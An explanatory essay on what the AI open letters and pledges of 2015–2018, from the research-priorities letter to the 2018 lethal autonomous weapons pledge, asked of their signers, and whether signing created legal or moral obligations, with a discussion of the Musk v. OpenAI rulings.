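# What AI safety open letters and pledges from 2015 to 2018 bound their signatories to

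## Which open letters and pledges were signed between 2015 and 2018?

Between 2015 and 2018, AI researchers, company founders and thousands of other people signed public statements about how to develop artificial intelligence and what not to use it for. The five main ones are a January 2015 open letter on research priorities, a July 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons, the Asilomar AI Principles of January 2017, an August 2017 open letter from company founders to the United Nations, and a July 2018 pledge on lethal autonomous weapons. An open letter is a published statement, usually addressed to a field, a government or the public, that people endorse by adding their names. The Asilomar AI Principles are a list of standards that the signers endorse without specifying who must carry them out. The 2018 pledge is the only one of the five in which the signers state what they themselves will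 not do.

All five statements appear on the website of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit that organised or helped to organise most of them. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, date its founding to 2014 and list among the founders Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, and the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna. FLI was still small when the first letter appeared, and the University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015) described it as a volunteer organisation. Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million the same month for research on keeping AI beneficial, as Galef (2015) reported in *January 2015 Newsletter*. Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, signed all five statements.

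### The January 2015 letter on robust and beneficial AI

The first letter came out of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) first conference, held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Organisers barred the press and prohibited sharing a speaker's remarks without permission (FLI, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*, 2015). They circulated the letter among the participants, according to a signer in a notice from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (2015). FLI published it on 11 January, the date of Galef (2015), *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*.

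It is unclear who wrote the letter. FLI called it "FLI-organized" and gave Tegmark as the contact for questions, but named no author. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) wrote the longer document attached to it, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which gives examples of the research that the letter recommended and credits two FLI organisers, Janos Kramar and Richard Mallah, with major input to the first draft. The journal *AI Magazine* printed the letter in December 2015 under the byline Russell, Dietterich, Horvitz and colleagues (2015), *Letter to the Editor*. That byline is weak evidence of who wrote the letter, because it is the first ten names on FLI's list of signers, in the same order.

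The letter's signers recommended more research on making AI systems reliable and useful to society. The letter has no named addressee, but this recommendation makes AI researchers and their funders its natural audience.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reports more than 70 signatories at launch. Many of them had just been in Puerto Rico. Three days later the University of Washington put the number in the hundreds, and by early 2016 Stuart Russell and colleagues put it at over 8,000. The counter on the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) now stands at 11,251. Signatories included many of the field's leaders at the time: Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who had led the revival of neural networks; all three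 founders of DeepMind; and Peter Norvig of Google. Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, all from outside the field, also signed.

### Autonomous weapons, the UN forum and the July 2015 letter

Three of the other four statements deal with weapons. A lethal autonomous weapon selects a human target and attacks without a person making the final decision. The term covers an armed quadcopter that searches for people who fit a description and kills them, but not a cruise missile or a drone whose pilot chooses each target remotely. *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018) also excludes automatic systems that only shoot down other weapons, on the grounds that "lethal" implies killing a human.

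States discuss autonomous weapons in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty forum dating from 1981. Its members negotiate limits on specific kinds of conventional weapons, such as blinding lasers. They work by consensus, so a single state can hold up a decision. According to *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020), they agreed in late 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, some months after the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants an international ban. The early talks were expert meetings. In December 2016 the member states agreed to move to formal discussions in a Group of Governmental Experts.

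Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, announced the July 2015 open letter on AI weapons in Buenos Aires at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the field's main annual gatherings. Walsh was one of the letter's organisers, and Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, wrote that FLI had "helped organize" it. FLI dates the announcement to 28 July, but the text was already online the day before, when Fortune (2015) covered it.

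The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) presented the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) as a letter to the United Nations, but the letter has no addressee. Only states could agree to the ban its signers wanted.

This letter gained signatures faster than the first and drew a different group of signers. Tegmark counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people by 29 July. A later copy from Stop Killer Robots (2015) lists 20,171 signers, about one in seven of them researchers (2,981). Belfield put the number of researchers at 4,500 by early 2020, and FLI's counter for all signers has since reached 34,378. Hawking, Musk, Wozniak and Hassabis signed, along with the linguist Noam Chomsky and several current and former presidents of AI societies. The count of researchers, a few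 thousand, is the appropriate figure when citing this letter as the view of AI researchers.

### The Asilomar AI Principles

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its second conference from 5 to 8 January 2017 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree on limits for genetic engineering. This time the organisers wanted the participants to work on a text together. FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the process.

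Before the meeting, the organisers read reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage the technology. They looked for overlaps, reduced the list to draft principles and surveyed the invitees, who suggested changes and additions. At Asilomar, small groups discussed a heavily revised list and returned detailed comments, several new principles and, in some cases, rival wordings of the same principle. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version. Each of the 23 published principles had the support of at least 90% of the participants.

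Requiring 90% agreement sets a high bar, but the 90% was of a fairly small group that FLI had picked. Blue and Hogan stress that attendance was by invitation only, and they argue that the process shut the public out of decisions about what AI should be for. They also put attendance at over 1,000, which looks like a mistake, because Conn (2017) names about 160 people in *Beneficial AI 2017*. Everyone who signed later could only accept or reject the finished text.

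How hard that group argued seems to have varied by table. *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), an attendee's post on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes most of the drafts as "generic platitudes". His own table, led by a philosophy professor, calmly reasoned its way to agreement. Friends at other tables reported reactions from eye-rolling to deep emotional investment, and one table apparently came close to blows. A high approval rate is easier to reach when the sentences are general, as his account suggests many of them were.

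The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the principles on 30 January 2017, as Cuthbertson (2017) reported in *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking warn of artificial intelligence arms race*. They are addressed to anyone who develops or governs AI. GeekWire counted more than 800 supporters at release, including Musk, Hawking, Hassabis and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The total had passed 1,500 by the next day, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017). FLI's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) page lists 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others in an older line of text, while its current counter shows 5,720. In the older count, these researchers made up about a third of the signers, a much larger share than for the weapons letter.

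### The August 2017 letter from company founders

The next statement had the narrowest audience of the five, as it was addressed to the CCW's member states, or "High Contracting Parties". The occasion was the cancelled first meeting of the new Group of Governmental Experts. The UN had called off the meeting because a few states had not paid their contributions. Walsh, who organised the letter, released it at IJCAI in Melbourne on 21 August 2017, the day the group should have met.

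This time he had sought out founders of AI and robotics companies rather than researchers in general. The first to sign was Ryan Gariepy of Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian firm that had already called for a ban. Musk, Hassabis and his DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman followed, as did Bengio, Hinton and Russell, each of whom had founded a company. The university's press release, which FLI republished as *Killer robots* (Future of Life Institute, 2017), counted 116 founders from 26 countries. *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban* (Conn, 2017) refers to nearly 100 companies, and the counter on *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) shows 110. Some entries on the list name two or more founders of the same firm, which may explain part of the difference.

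The press release also went further than the letter, describing the founders as urging a ban. Fortune (2017) noted that the letter itself was more cautious. Headlines from that week therefore overstate what the signers demanded.

### The July 2018 pledge

Tegmark announced the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge on 18 July 2018, again at IJCAI, which met that year in Stockholm. FLI organised it, and Walsh was also a key organiser. The signers called on governments to create laws and norms against these weapons and invited companies, other organisations and individuals to join them in pledging not to be involved with them.

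Conn reported that over 160 organisations from 36 countries and 2,400 individuals from 90 countries had signed the pledge by launch day. The organisations included Google DeepMind, University College London, the XPRIZE Foundation and Clearpath, and the individuals included Musk, Hassabis, Russell, Bengio and Walsh. The counter on the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) has since reached 5,218, organisations and individuals combined, far fewer than the 34,378 for the 2015 weapons letter. One possible reason is that promising something about one's own conduct is a greater commitment than calling for others to act, but the subject was also no longer new when the pledge came out.

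### Which dates to trust

FLI's pages are the natural place to look up these statements, but none of the five dates printed there matches the statement's public launch.

| Statement | Public launch | Date on FLI's page |
|---|---|---|
| Letter on robust and beneficial AI | 11 January 2015 | 28 October 2015 |
| Letter on autonomous weapons | 28 July 2015 | 9 February 2016 |
| Asilomar AI Principles | 30 January 2017 | 11 August 2017 |
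| Founders' letter to the CCW | 21 August 2017 | 20 August 2017 |
| Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge | 18 July 2018 | 6 June 2018 |

Time zones probably explain the one-day gap for the founders' letter, since a Monday morning in Melbourne is still Sunday in the United States. The other gaps run from six weeks to more than nine months. The June date for the pledge may be the day FLI set up the page to collect names, because thousands had signed before the announcement. FLI also edited some pages later. Its account of the Asilomar drafting is dated 18 January 2017, twelve days before the principles came out, yet it describes them as having become influential.

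FLI kept accepting signatures for the weapons letter, the principles and the pledge long after launch, so the latest totals include people who signed years later, when opinions had changed.

A signature on any of these texts could have served as a commitment, a signal or a way to build norms. A commitment would bind the signer to do or avoid something, and give others grounds to object if the signer did otherwise. A signal would show outsiders what the signer believed or intended, provided that insincere people were less likely to sign. Norm-building would help shift what researchers, companies and states regard as acceptable, even if some signers never changed what they did.

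## What did each text ask its signers to do?

Of the five statements, only the 2018 pledge contains a promise, and its wording doesn't settle some important cases. The signers of the other four said what they believed and what should happen.

### Asserting, asking and promising

Philosophers of language have studied the difference between agreeing with something and promising to do it. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), J. L. Austin pointed out that some utterances describe nothing and are neither true nor false. Saying "I do" at a wedding, for example, is part of getting married. Philosophers call the things people do by speaking, such as promising or stating a fact, speech acts. In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), John Searle divided them into five classes by purpose.

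Three of these classes cover nearly everything in the five statements. An assertion commits the speaker to something being true. A request, which Searle calls a "directive", is an attempt to get the hearer to act, and can be as gentle as advice or as forceful as an order. A promise, the standard example of what Austin and Searle call a "commissive", commits the speaker to some future action. The other two classes are expressions of feeling, such as thanks, and declarations that change a situation by themselves, such as "You're fired".

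Assertions, requests and promises fail in different ways. If someone says a bridge is safe and it collapses, the statement was false. If they ask the city to repair the bridge and the city does nothing, the request has failed, but they have not broken their word. If they promised to repair it themselves and did not, they have broken a promise. Similarly, a person who calls for a ban on a weapon and then builds it may be a hypocrite, but has not broken a promise.

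Words alone do not always show which kind of act a speaker is performing. "You'll be more punctual in the future", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Speech Acts*, could be a prediction, a command or a threat. Searle removed "intend" and "favor" from Austin's list of commissive verbs (verbs that commit the speaker to doing something). A person can favour a policy without committing to anything.

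The table below applies these classes to the main sentences of each statement.

| Statement | Wording | Kind of act | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research letter, January 2015 | Research on robust and beneficial AI is "important and timely" | Assertion | Nobody |
| Research letter, January 2015 | "We recommend expanded research" | Request | Not stated |
| Weapons letter, July 2015 | Most AI researchers "have no interest in building AI weapons" | Assertion | Nobody |
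| Weapons letter, July 2015 | A ban should prevent an AI arms race | Request | Not stated, but only states could agree to a ban |
| Asilomar principles, January 2017 | 22 principles on what "should" or "must" happen | Assertion about what is right, perhaps also a request | Not stated in 19 of the 22 |
| Asilomar principles, January 2017 | Designers and builders share moral responsibility for how people use advanced AI | Assertion | Designers and builders, with no specific task |
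| Founders' letter, August 2017 | "entreat", "urge" and "implore" | Request | Member states of the CCW |
| Weapons pledge, July 2018 | Nobody should delegate the decision to kill to a machine | Assertion | Nobody in particular |
| Weapons pledge, July 2018 | Calls for laws and for more signers | Request | Governments, companies and individuals |
| Weapons pledge, July 2018 | "we will neither participate in nor support" lethal autonomous weapons | Promise | The signers |

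### The research letter and its press coverage

Most of the January 2015 letter describes the state of AI research and its possible benefits. One sentence near the end recommends more research. The letter does not specify who should do this research, how much of it they should do or by when, so a signer could do none without contradicting it.

The same sentence ends with the letter's strongest phrase, "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". In context, the phrase explains what "robust and beneficial" means, although the word "our" makes it sound a little like a promise by the people who build the systems. No signer promised to hold back a system that didn't do what they wanted.

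The letter's signers wanted more research and did not mention coordinating or restraining anyone's work, but journalists called it a pledge within days. *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* (BBC, 2015) wrongly reported that Hawking, Musk and others were pledging to ensure that AI research benefits humanity. *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015) also wrongly described the letter as a pledge to coordinate progress carefully so that AI would not grow beyond human control.

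Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) attacked both reports and called the BBC's headline a falsehood. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who contributed to FLI's letter, told the magazine's reporter that its purpose was to calm public fears and draw attention to nearer problems, such as systems that reach their goals in unexpected ways. Krakovna said that FLI had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible people. Popular Science later conceded that it had underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence, but this does not affect its point about the wording. FLI's announcement, by Galef, accurately described the signers as "arguing" that such research was timely.

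### The letters on autonomous weapons

The July 2015 letter comes closer to addressing the signers' own conduct. Its signers compare AI researchers with chemists and biologists, most of whom do not want to build chemical or biological weapons, and write that most AI researchers "have no interest in building AI weapons". Because this claim is only about most researchers, it could be true even if a signer did want to build AI weapons.

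The claim was probably about right. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. Among the researchers who opposed such work, 75% said they would avoid it themselves. The other quarter were not necessarily willing to build weapons, since respondents could choose several reactions and fewer than 1% of the opponents said they would do nothing. But the gap is a reason not to treat a signature against autonomous weapons as a personal refusal to work on them.

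The Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter ends with a request for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", which leaves out defensive weapons and those under meaningful human control. The 2018 pledge has neither exception. A sentry gun that shoots people who cross a border might escape the ban as a defensive weapon, but it fits the pledge's wording if it selects and shoots them without human intervention. People who signed both texts accepted a wider restriction for themselves than they had asked states to adopt.

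The 2017 founders' letter consists of background, warnings and requests. "Entreat", the first of its three main verbs, appears in Searle's list of verbs for directives. The founders asked the member states to look for ways to prevent an arms race and protect civilians, and to double their efforts at the meeting planned for November. They also wrote that they felt "especially responsible in raising this alarm", because others could repurpose their technologies for weapons. They accepted a responsibility to warn people, but none of them undertook to stop selling those technologies to weapons makers. The closest thing to an offer in the Future of Life Institute's text is a remark that many of the companies' researchers and engineers were eager to give technical advice.

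### "Should" and "must" in the Asilomar principles

Of the 23 Asilomar principles, 19 use "should" to set a standard, three use "must", and the one on responsibility uses neither. It describes designers and builders of advanced AI as "stakeholders in the moral implications" of its use.

The three "must" principles are the most demanding, but each depends on a word that the signers left undefined. The use of AI on personal data must not "unreasonably" curtail people's liberty. Planning for catastrophic risks must be "commensurate" with their expected impact. Systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves must be under "strict" safety and control measures, but two developers could both accept this principle and disagree about which measures it requires.

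The principles rarely identify who has to meet them. The one on lethal autonomous weapons is typical. It states only that an arms race in them "should be avoided", which a reader could take as a task for governments, arms companies or researchers. Only four of the 23 principles name anyone who acts or bears responsibility. One states that "humans" should choose whether to delegate decisions to AI, and another that "we" should avoid strong assumptions about the limits of future AI. The third, on responsibility, names designers and builders but gives them no particular task. The fourth, on race avoidance, states that teams developing AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards".

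This last principle comes closest to a duty for some of the signers, because many of them led or worked in such teams. But even a team leader who signed it only agreed that teams should cooperate, and didn't promise that their own team would. On its signature form, the Future of Life Institute also invites people only to demonstrate their "support".

Comments that the Future of Life Institute collected from signers show that a signature could be only loosely related to a person's views and plans. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, and Stefano Ermon of Stanford both endorsed the same list of principles. Weld agreed with the principle on future capabilities but said it bothered him, because he thought it implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, a concern he considered a distraction from problems such as job loss. Ermon went further than the principle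 on the arms race, saying that he did not want his contributions to the field to help develop weapons at all.

Roger Clarke, a critic of AI principles documents in general, concludes that they do not actually oblige any organisation to do or not do anything. This accurately describes the Asilomar wording.

### The promise in the 2018 pledge

The 2018 pledge begins much like the earlier weapons letters, with claims about the dangers of autonomous weapons and a call for governments to act. The signers then promise to stay out of lethal autonomous weapons altogether: they "will neither participate in nor support" developing, manufacturing, trading or using them. A report from The Verge, which MacSurfer (2018) reprinted, noted that this was the first time the people involved had individually pledged not to develop such weapons.

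Conn's press release paraphrases the promise as "vowing never to develop them". This leaves out manufacture, trade and use, and adds the word "never".

**What counts as support?** The pledge does not define "support", but the word presumably covers more than participating in development, as an engineer does by writing targeting software for an autonomous weapon. The signature form on the Future of Life Institute's page uses the word to mean approval: "To express your support, please add your name below". The promise probably uses it more broadly. If it meant only approval, signers could not speak in favour of autonomous weapons but could still sell parts to the people who make them, which is hard to believe of a promise that also covers manufacture and trade.

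Reading "support" as any contribution at all is no better, because it would include publishing a paper that a weapons laboratory later found useful, and hardly any AI researcher could keep that promise. The most sensible reading is that signers promised not to give money, technology or expertise to a project when they knew, or could easily have found out, that it was meant to produce lethal autonomous weapons. The text does not state this condition about knowledge, but a promise expresses an intention, as Searle notes, and it is hard to intend to stay out of a project one has no way of knowing about.

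Some signers chose a stricter standard. Lucid, an AI company that signed as an organisation, said in a statement that it would not allow any of its AI technology to be used for weaponry (Conn, 2018, *About the LAWS Pledge*). That covers ordinary weapons as well as autonomous ones, and use by customers as well as by Lucid itself.

Selling a general-purpose model to an army does not by itself break the pledge. The pledge opens with the need to distinguish "between acceptable and unacceptable uses" of AI in military systems, so its signers accepted that some military uses were legitimate. Researchers in the 2021 survey made a similar distinction. 58% strongly opposed work by others on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 20% strongly opposed such work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and 6% on military logistics.

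The pledge clearly covers a company that helps an army connect a model to a drone that chooses and kills people, and clearly does not cover an army that uses the same model to schedule truck repairs. It is less clear whether the pledge covers a company that sells the model for any lawful purpose and leaves the army to build the drone alone. That company has supplied an essential part, but it has not worked on the weapon and may never hear of it. The pledge does not specify whether a seller has to ask what the buyer plans to do, or restrict the model's uses in the contract. A company could therefore defend the sale under the narrower readings of "support", and a critic could object under the broader ones.

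The pledge concerns weapons that select and engage targets "without human intervention". In *Warfare*, an encyclopedia entry, Nathan Reitinger discusses a sentry gun that picks and attacks targets by itself once a commander switches it on. The commander is "on the loop", meaning they can switch the gun off but do not approve each shot. Reitinger argues that this arrangement differs from a fully autonomous weapon mostly in degree.

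The press release has a stricter test than the pledge. By Conn's definition, a gun that fires unless a supervisor objects is autonomous, because no person makes the final decision. Under the pledge's wording, a signer could argue that the power to object counts as human intervention. Both tests are hard to apply to another example from The Verge, in which a gun turret finds its own targets and a person formally makes the decision but only rubber-stamps the turret's choices.

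Heather Roff, an autonomous weapons researcher whom the Future of Life Institute interviewed, offers a more demanding standard. She argues that a human commander has a moral duty to take precautions and judge proportionality in each attack, and that a weapon cannot do this for them. A person who only presses "approve" would not meet this standard, but the pledge's signers did not adopt it.

Governments have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons either, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. Its *What are LAWS?* counts even anti-personnel mines among the weapons with autonomous functions. Paul Scharre, a military analyst, told The Verge that at least 30 nations already had supervised autonomous weapons to defend against rockets and missiles. He thought most governments agreed with the pledge's main promise and that the real debate was about the "middle space",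 on which he found the press release somewhat ambiguous.

The word "lethal" is also unclear. The University of Queensland's *Autonomous weapon systems* notes that people who use the word generally do not explain it, although some use it to separate weapons aimed at people from weapons aimed at objects. An autonomous missile that hunts tanks does not fit neatly into either group, because it is aimed at an object but kills the crew. The pledge's wording probably covers such a missile, since it is lethal in the ordinary sense, though a signer would have grounds to disagree.

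**Does the promise lapse once laws exist?** The promise follows the words "These currently being absent", where "these" refers to strong international norms, regulations and laws. The phrase could explain why the signers had to act first, in which case the promise continues after governments act. It may instead limit the promise to the period before the laws exist.

The first reading is more natural. The signers wrote that they were holding themselves to "a high standard", and people who want a promise to expire usually include an end date or a condition. The difference matters little if states ban all lethal autonomous weapons, because the law would then forbid what the signers had already given up. It matters more if states allow some of them. The Future of Life Institute now wants to ban autonomous weapons that target humans, are highly unpredictable or operate beyond meaningful human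 control, and to regulate the rest, according to its page on its current position. Such a treaty might permit the tank-hunting missile under certain rules. A signer could then build it only if the promise had lapsed.

In September 2026, ministers and UN officials were still urging states to begin negotiating a treaty, so the laws the signers had in mind did not yet exist.

### An engineer whose software ends up in a drone

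An engineer who signed the pledge in July 2018 might work for a company that makes vision software for farm drones. The software finds people in aerial images so that the drones can avoid them, but it could also help a weapon find people to attack. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) warns that AI research may increasingly produce hardware and software with both civilian and military uses.

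Suppose the company publishes the code, and an arms manufacturer the engineer has never heard of builds it into a quadcopter that hunts people without human control. The engineer has not participated in developing the weapon. Her work contributed to it, but she did not know about the project and had no chance to refuse, so under the most sensible reading of "support" she has kept her promise.

Her company might instead sell the software to a defence contractor that puts it in a drone whose pilot approves every strike. The pledge doesn't cover remotely piloted drones, so the engineer could even work on the project directly. If the contractor later adds a mode in which the drone attacks any person it has identified unless the pilot cancels within ten seconds, the drone becomes a lethal autonomous weapon by Conn's test, because nobody has to authorise the attack. The pledge's own wording is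 open to dispute in this case, since the pilot can still intervene.

If the contractor then asks the engineer to make the software recognise people more reliably at night, she has to decide whether to do it, knowing what the drone does and that her improvement would make it deadlier. If the drone counts as autonomous, doing the work breaks the promise, whether the work is called participation or support.

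Refusing the task may not be enough, because her company still collects licence fees from the contractor and she still maintains the general version of the software, which the drone also uses. It is unclear whether routine maintenance counts as support, and the pledge contains no instruction to resign, protest or ask for the contract to end. In the 2021 survey, though, 31% of researchers said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25% said they would speak out publicly.

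### Signing as a person and signing for an organisation

Only the engineer had signed in this example, so her company would not have broken any promise. FLI listed the pledge's organisational and individual signers separately, and the two kinds of signature cover different conduct.

Google DeepMind is first on the Future of Life Institute's list of organisations. Its signature covers the company's work, including work by employees who never signed. All three of its co-founders and many of its researchers also signed as individuals, and a personal promise still applies if the signer changes employers. Engadget's *DeepMind, Elon Musk and others pledge not to make autonomous AI weapons* listed DeepMind among the organisations and its founders among the individuals.

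Musk signed as an individual. FLI's entry for him gives SpaceX, Tesla and OpenAI as affiliations, but none of the three is on FLI's published list of organisations. (The list does include a TeslaVision Corporation, which appears to be a different company.) Musk would still break his own promise if he ordered SpaceX to build a lethal autonomous weapon, even though SpaceX made no promise itself. But SpaceX could build one after he left without necessarily breaking anyone's promise.

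Jeffrey Dean, who led Google's AI research at the time, signed the pledge as an individual, as did many Google engineers, but Google itself is not on the organisations' list. DeepMind belonged to Google, and the pledge has no clause on what a subsidiary's signature means for its parent company. University College London signed as an organisation, but it is unclear how far a university can make this promise, because universities usually give professors a good deal of freedom in what they study.

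The 2017 founders' letter is less clear than the pledge about whether its signers were acting for themselves or for their companies. It begins "As companies", and the page invites readers to add their company, but the names listed are those of founders. The Future of Life Institute's press release nonetheless described the letter as the first joint stance by AI and robotics companies. That was a reasonable simplification for founders who still ran their firms. But one signer, Alain Garnier, is listed partly as the founder of ARISEM, and the list notes that Thales, a large French defence contractor, had since acquired that company. Nothing suggests that he was speaking for Thales.

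Companies could cause the same confusion themselves. In July 2015 the vision company EDGE3 Technologies announced in *EDGE3 Signs Open Letter from AI and Robotics Researchers* (2015) that it had signed the weapons letter, although the letter was written on behalf of researchers and contains no promise by any company. EDGE3 later signed the 2018 pledge as an organisation, and in doing so it did make a promise about its own conduct.

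## Did a signature create a legal or moral obligation?

Courts usually enforce a promise only if someone gave something in return for it or lost something by trusting it. Signing a web page involves neither, so it is very unlikely that anyone took on a legal duty by signing the 2018 pledge or the Asilomar principles. Companies that advertised their signatures come closest to having one. The pledge is harder to dismiss as a moral obligation, although philosophers disagree about who could hold a signer to it and who could release them from it.

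### Contract and reliance

In the United States and England, a contract needs an agreement, an exchange and reasonably definite terms. In the exchange, which lawyers call consideration, each side gives or promises something to get something from the other. Someone who promises a neighbour a free piano can usually back out, while someone who agrees to sell it for $200 cannot.

It is hard to find an exchange in the 2018 pledge. FLI collected the names but offered nothing for them. The most plausible exchange is among the signers, with each giving up work on autonomous weapons because the others did. US courts have sometimes accepted a similar argument about charitable donations, treating donors' promises to a common fund as made in return for one another. But the pledge's signers did not make their promise conditional on anyone else's. Their invitation for others to join was in a separate sentence,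 and the first signers cannot have bargained for the promises of people who signed years later. The terms are also uncertain, because the signers did not define "support".

The Asilomar principles fail at an earlier step, since their signers did not offer to do anything.

Some legal systems do not require an exchange for a promise to be binding. Scots law, for example, can enforce a one-sided promise, but only if the promiser meant to take on a legal obligation. The form under the pledge is worded as an invitation "to express your support", which is poor evidence that signatories meant to take one on.

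Promissory estoppel can make a promise enforceable even if nothing was exchanged for it. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, a court may enforce a promise if the promiser should have expected someone to act on it, someone did, and only enforcement can avoid injustice. California courts also ask whether the promise was clear and whether the person who relied on it acted reasonably and was harmed as a result.

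The strongest legal claim based on relying on the pledge would probably come from an employee. Suppose an AI company signs the pledge and mentions it to recruits, and a researcher turns down a better-paid job to work there. Two years later, the company starts building autonomous weapons and she resigns. The company should have foreseen that she might rely on its promise, and she can calculate her loss. The company would reply that it had promised her nothing personally and that the pledge was not part of her employment contract. A court might well agree. Even if she won, the court would be more likely to award her money than to order the company to stop the project. Her claim would be weaker in England, where promissory estoppel generally works only as a defence.

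People rely much less on an individual's signature, since few change their plans because a professor they have never met signed a letter or pledge.

### The founding promises in Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI tested how far a court would hold an AI organisation to its founders' early statements. Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, and Musk donated about $38 million. He sued in August 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had promised him that OpenAI would remain an open-source nonprofit and had then moved its staff and technology into a for-profit company. He had much more evidence, including emails written to him personally, than someone would have in a complaint based on a signed open letter or pledge.

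Even so, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Musk's claim that the emails formed an express contract in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025). She allowed him to argue that the two sides' conduct had created an implied contract, but he later chose instead to claim unjust enrichment, meaning that OpenAI had unfairly kept a benefit at his expense.

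The same order is relevant to open letters because it deals with a public statement of purpose. On 11 December 2015, OpenAI announced on its website that it would benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Musk claimed that this was false advertising under California law. Gonzalez Rogers rejected the claim because Musk had not relied on the announcement. By his own account, he had already agreed to fund the project in June and had helped to write the text.

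Musk's claim that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust got further. A charitable trust arises when someone gives property intending the recipient to use it for a particular charitable purpose. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a business law professor, told Fortune (2025) that a donor with no binding contract cannot control whether a nonprofit converts. Judge Gonzalez Rogers was also doubtful at first. In March 2025 she refused to block the conversion, ruling that Musk had not shown he was likely to win (Fortune, 2025). She found no contract or gift document with terms and conditions, only emails, and called the merits a "toss-up", according to Courthouse News.

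Her later ruling, published on FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, is less strict than Tewari's view. After a hearing in January 2026, she held that a donor can sue to enforce a charitable trust. A gift for a specific purpose can create such a trust, even if the organisation already pursues that purpose, but a gift for the organisation's general purposes does not. Musk said he had given the money on the conditions that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and open source. She left for trial the question of whether he had attached those conditions.

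She also let a fraud claim go to trial. Under California law, a person who makes a promise without intending to keep it misrepresents a fact, namely their own intention. Brockman wrote in his private notes in November 2017, around the time he and Altman were reassuring Musk, that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they converted three months later "then it was a lie". By the same rule, an engineer who signed the 2018 pledge while secretly planning an autonomous weapon would have misrepresented his intentions, but one who signed sincerely and joined a weapons company five years later would not. Even the insincere engineer would be liable only to someone who had reasonably relied on his signature and suffered a loss as a result.

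The trial ended in May 2026 without a ruling on the merits. After two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late, Fortune (2026) reported. The jury's role was advisory, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), but Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict. OpenAI had argued that the three-year time limit had run out because Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the caps on investors' profits, as the Daily Journal explained. He said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, according to The Decoder (2026).

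The verdict therefore does not settle whether founders must honour their public statements of purpose. The earlier orders are more useful. Under them, a conditional gift, or a private assurance that someone acted on, was enough to reach trial, but the public announcement Musk relied on was not. Someone who gave money to a signer's laboratory on condition that it stay out of autonomous weapons might have a good claim, but the claim would rest on the gift. The laboratory's signature would at most help to show what both sides had understood.

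### What companies tell customers and investors

The best argument for enforcing a public AI commitment comes from consumer protection law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act without proving that a contract existed or that any particular customer relied on the claim. It asks whether a statement is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and whether it is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do.

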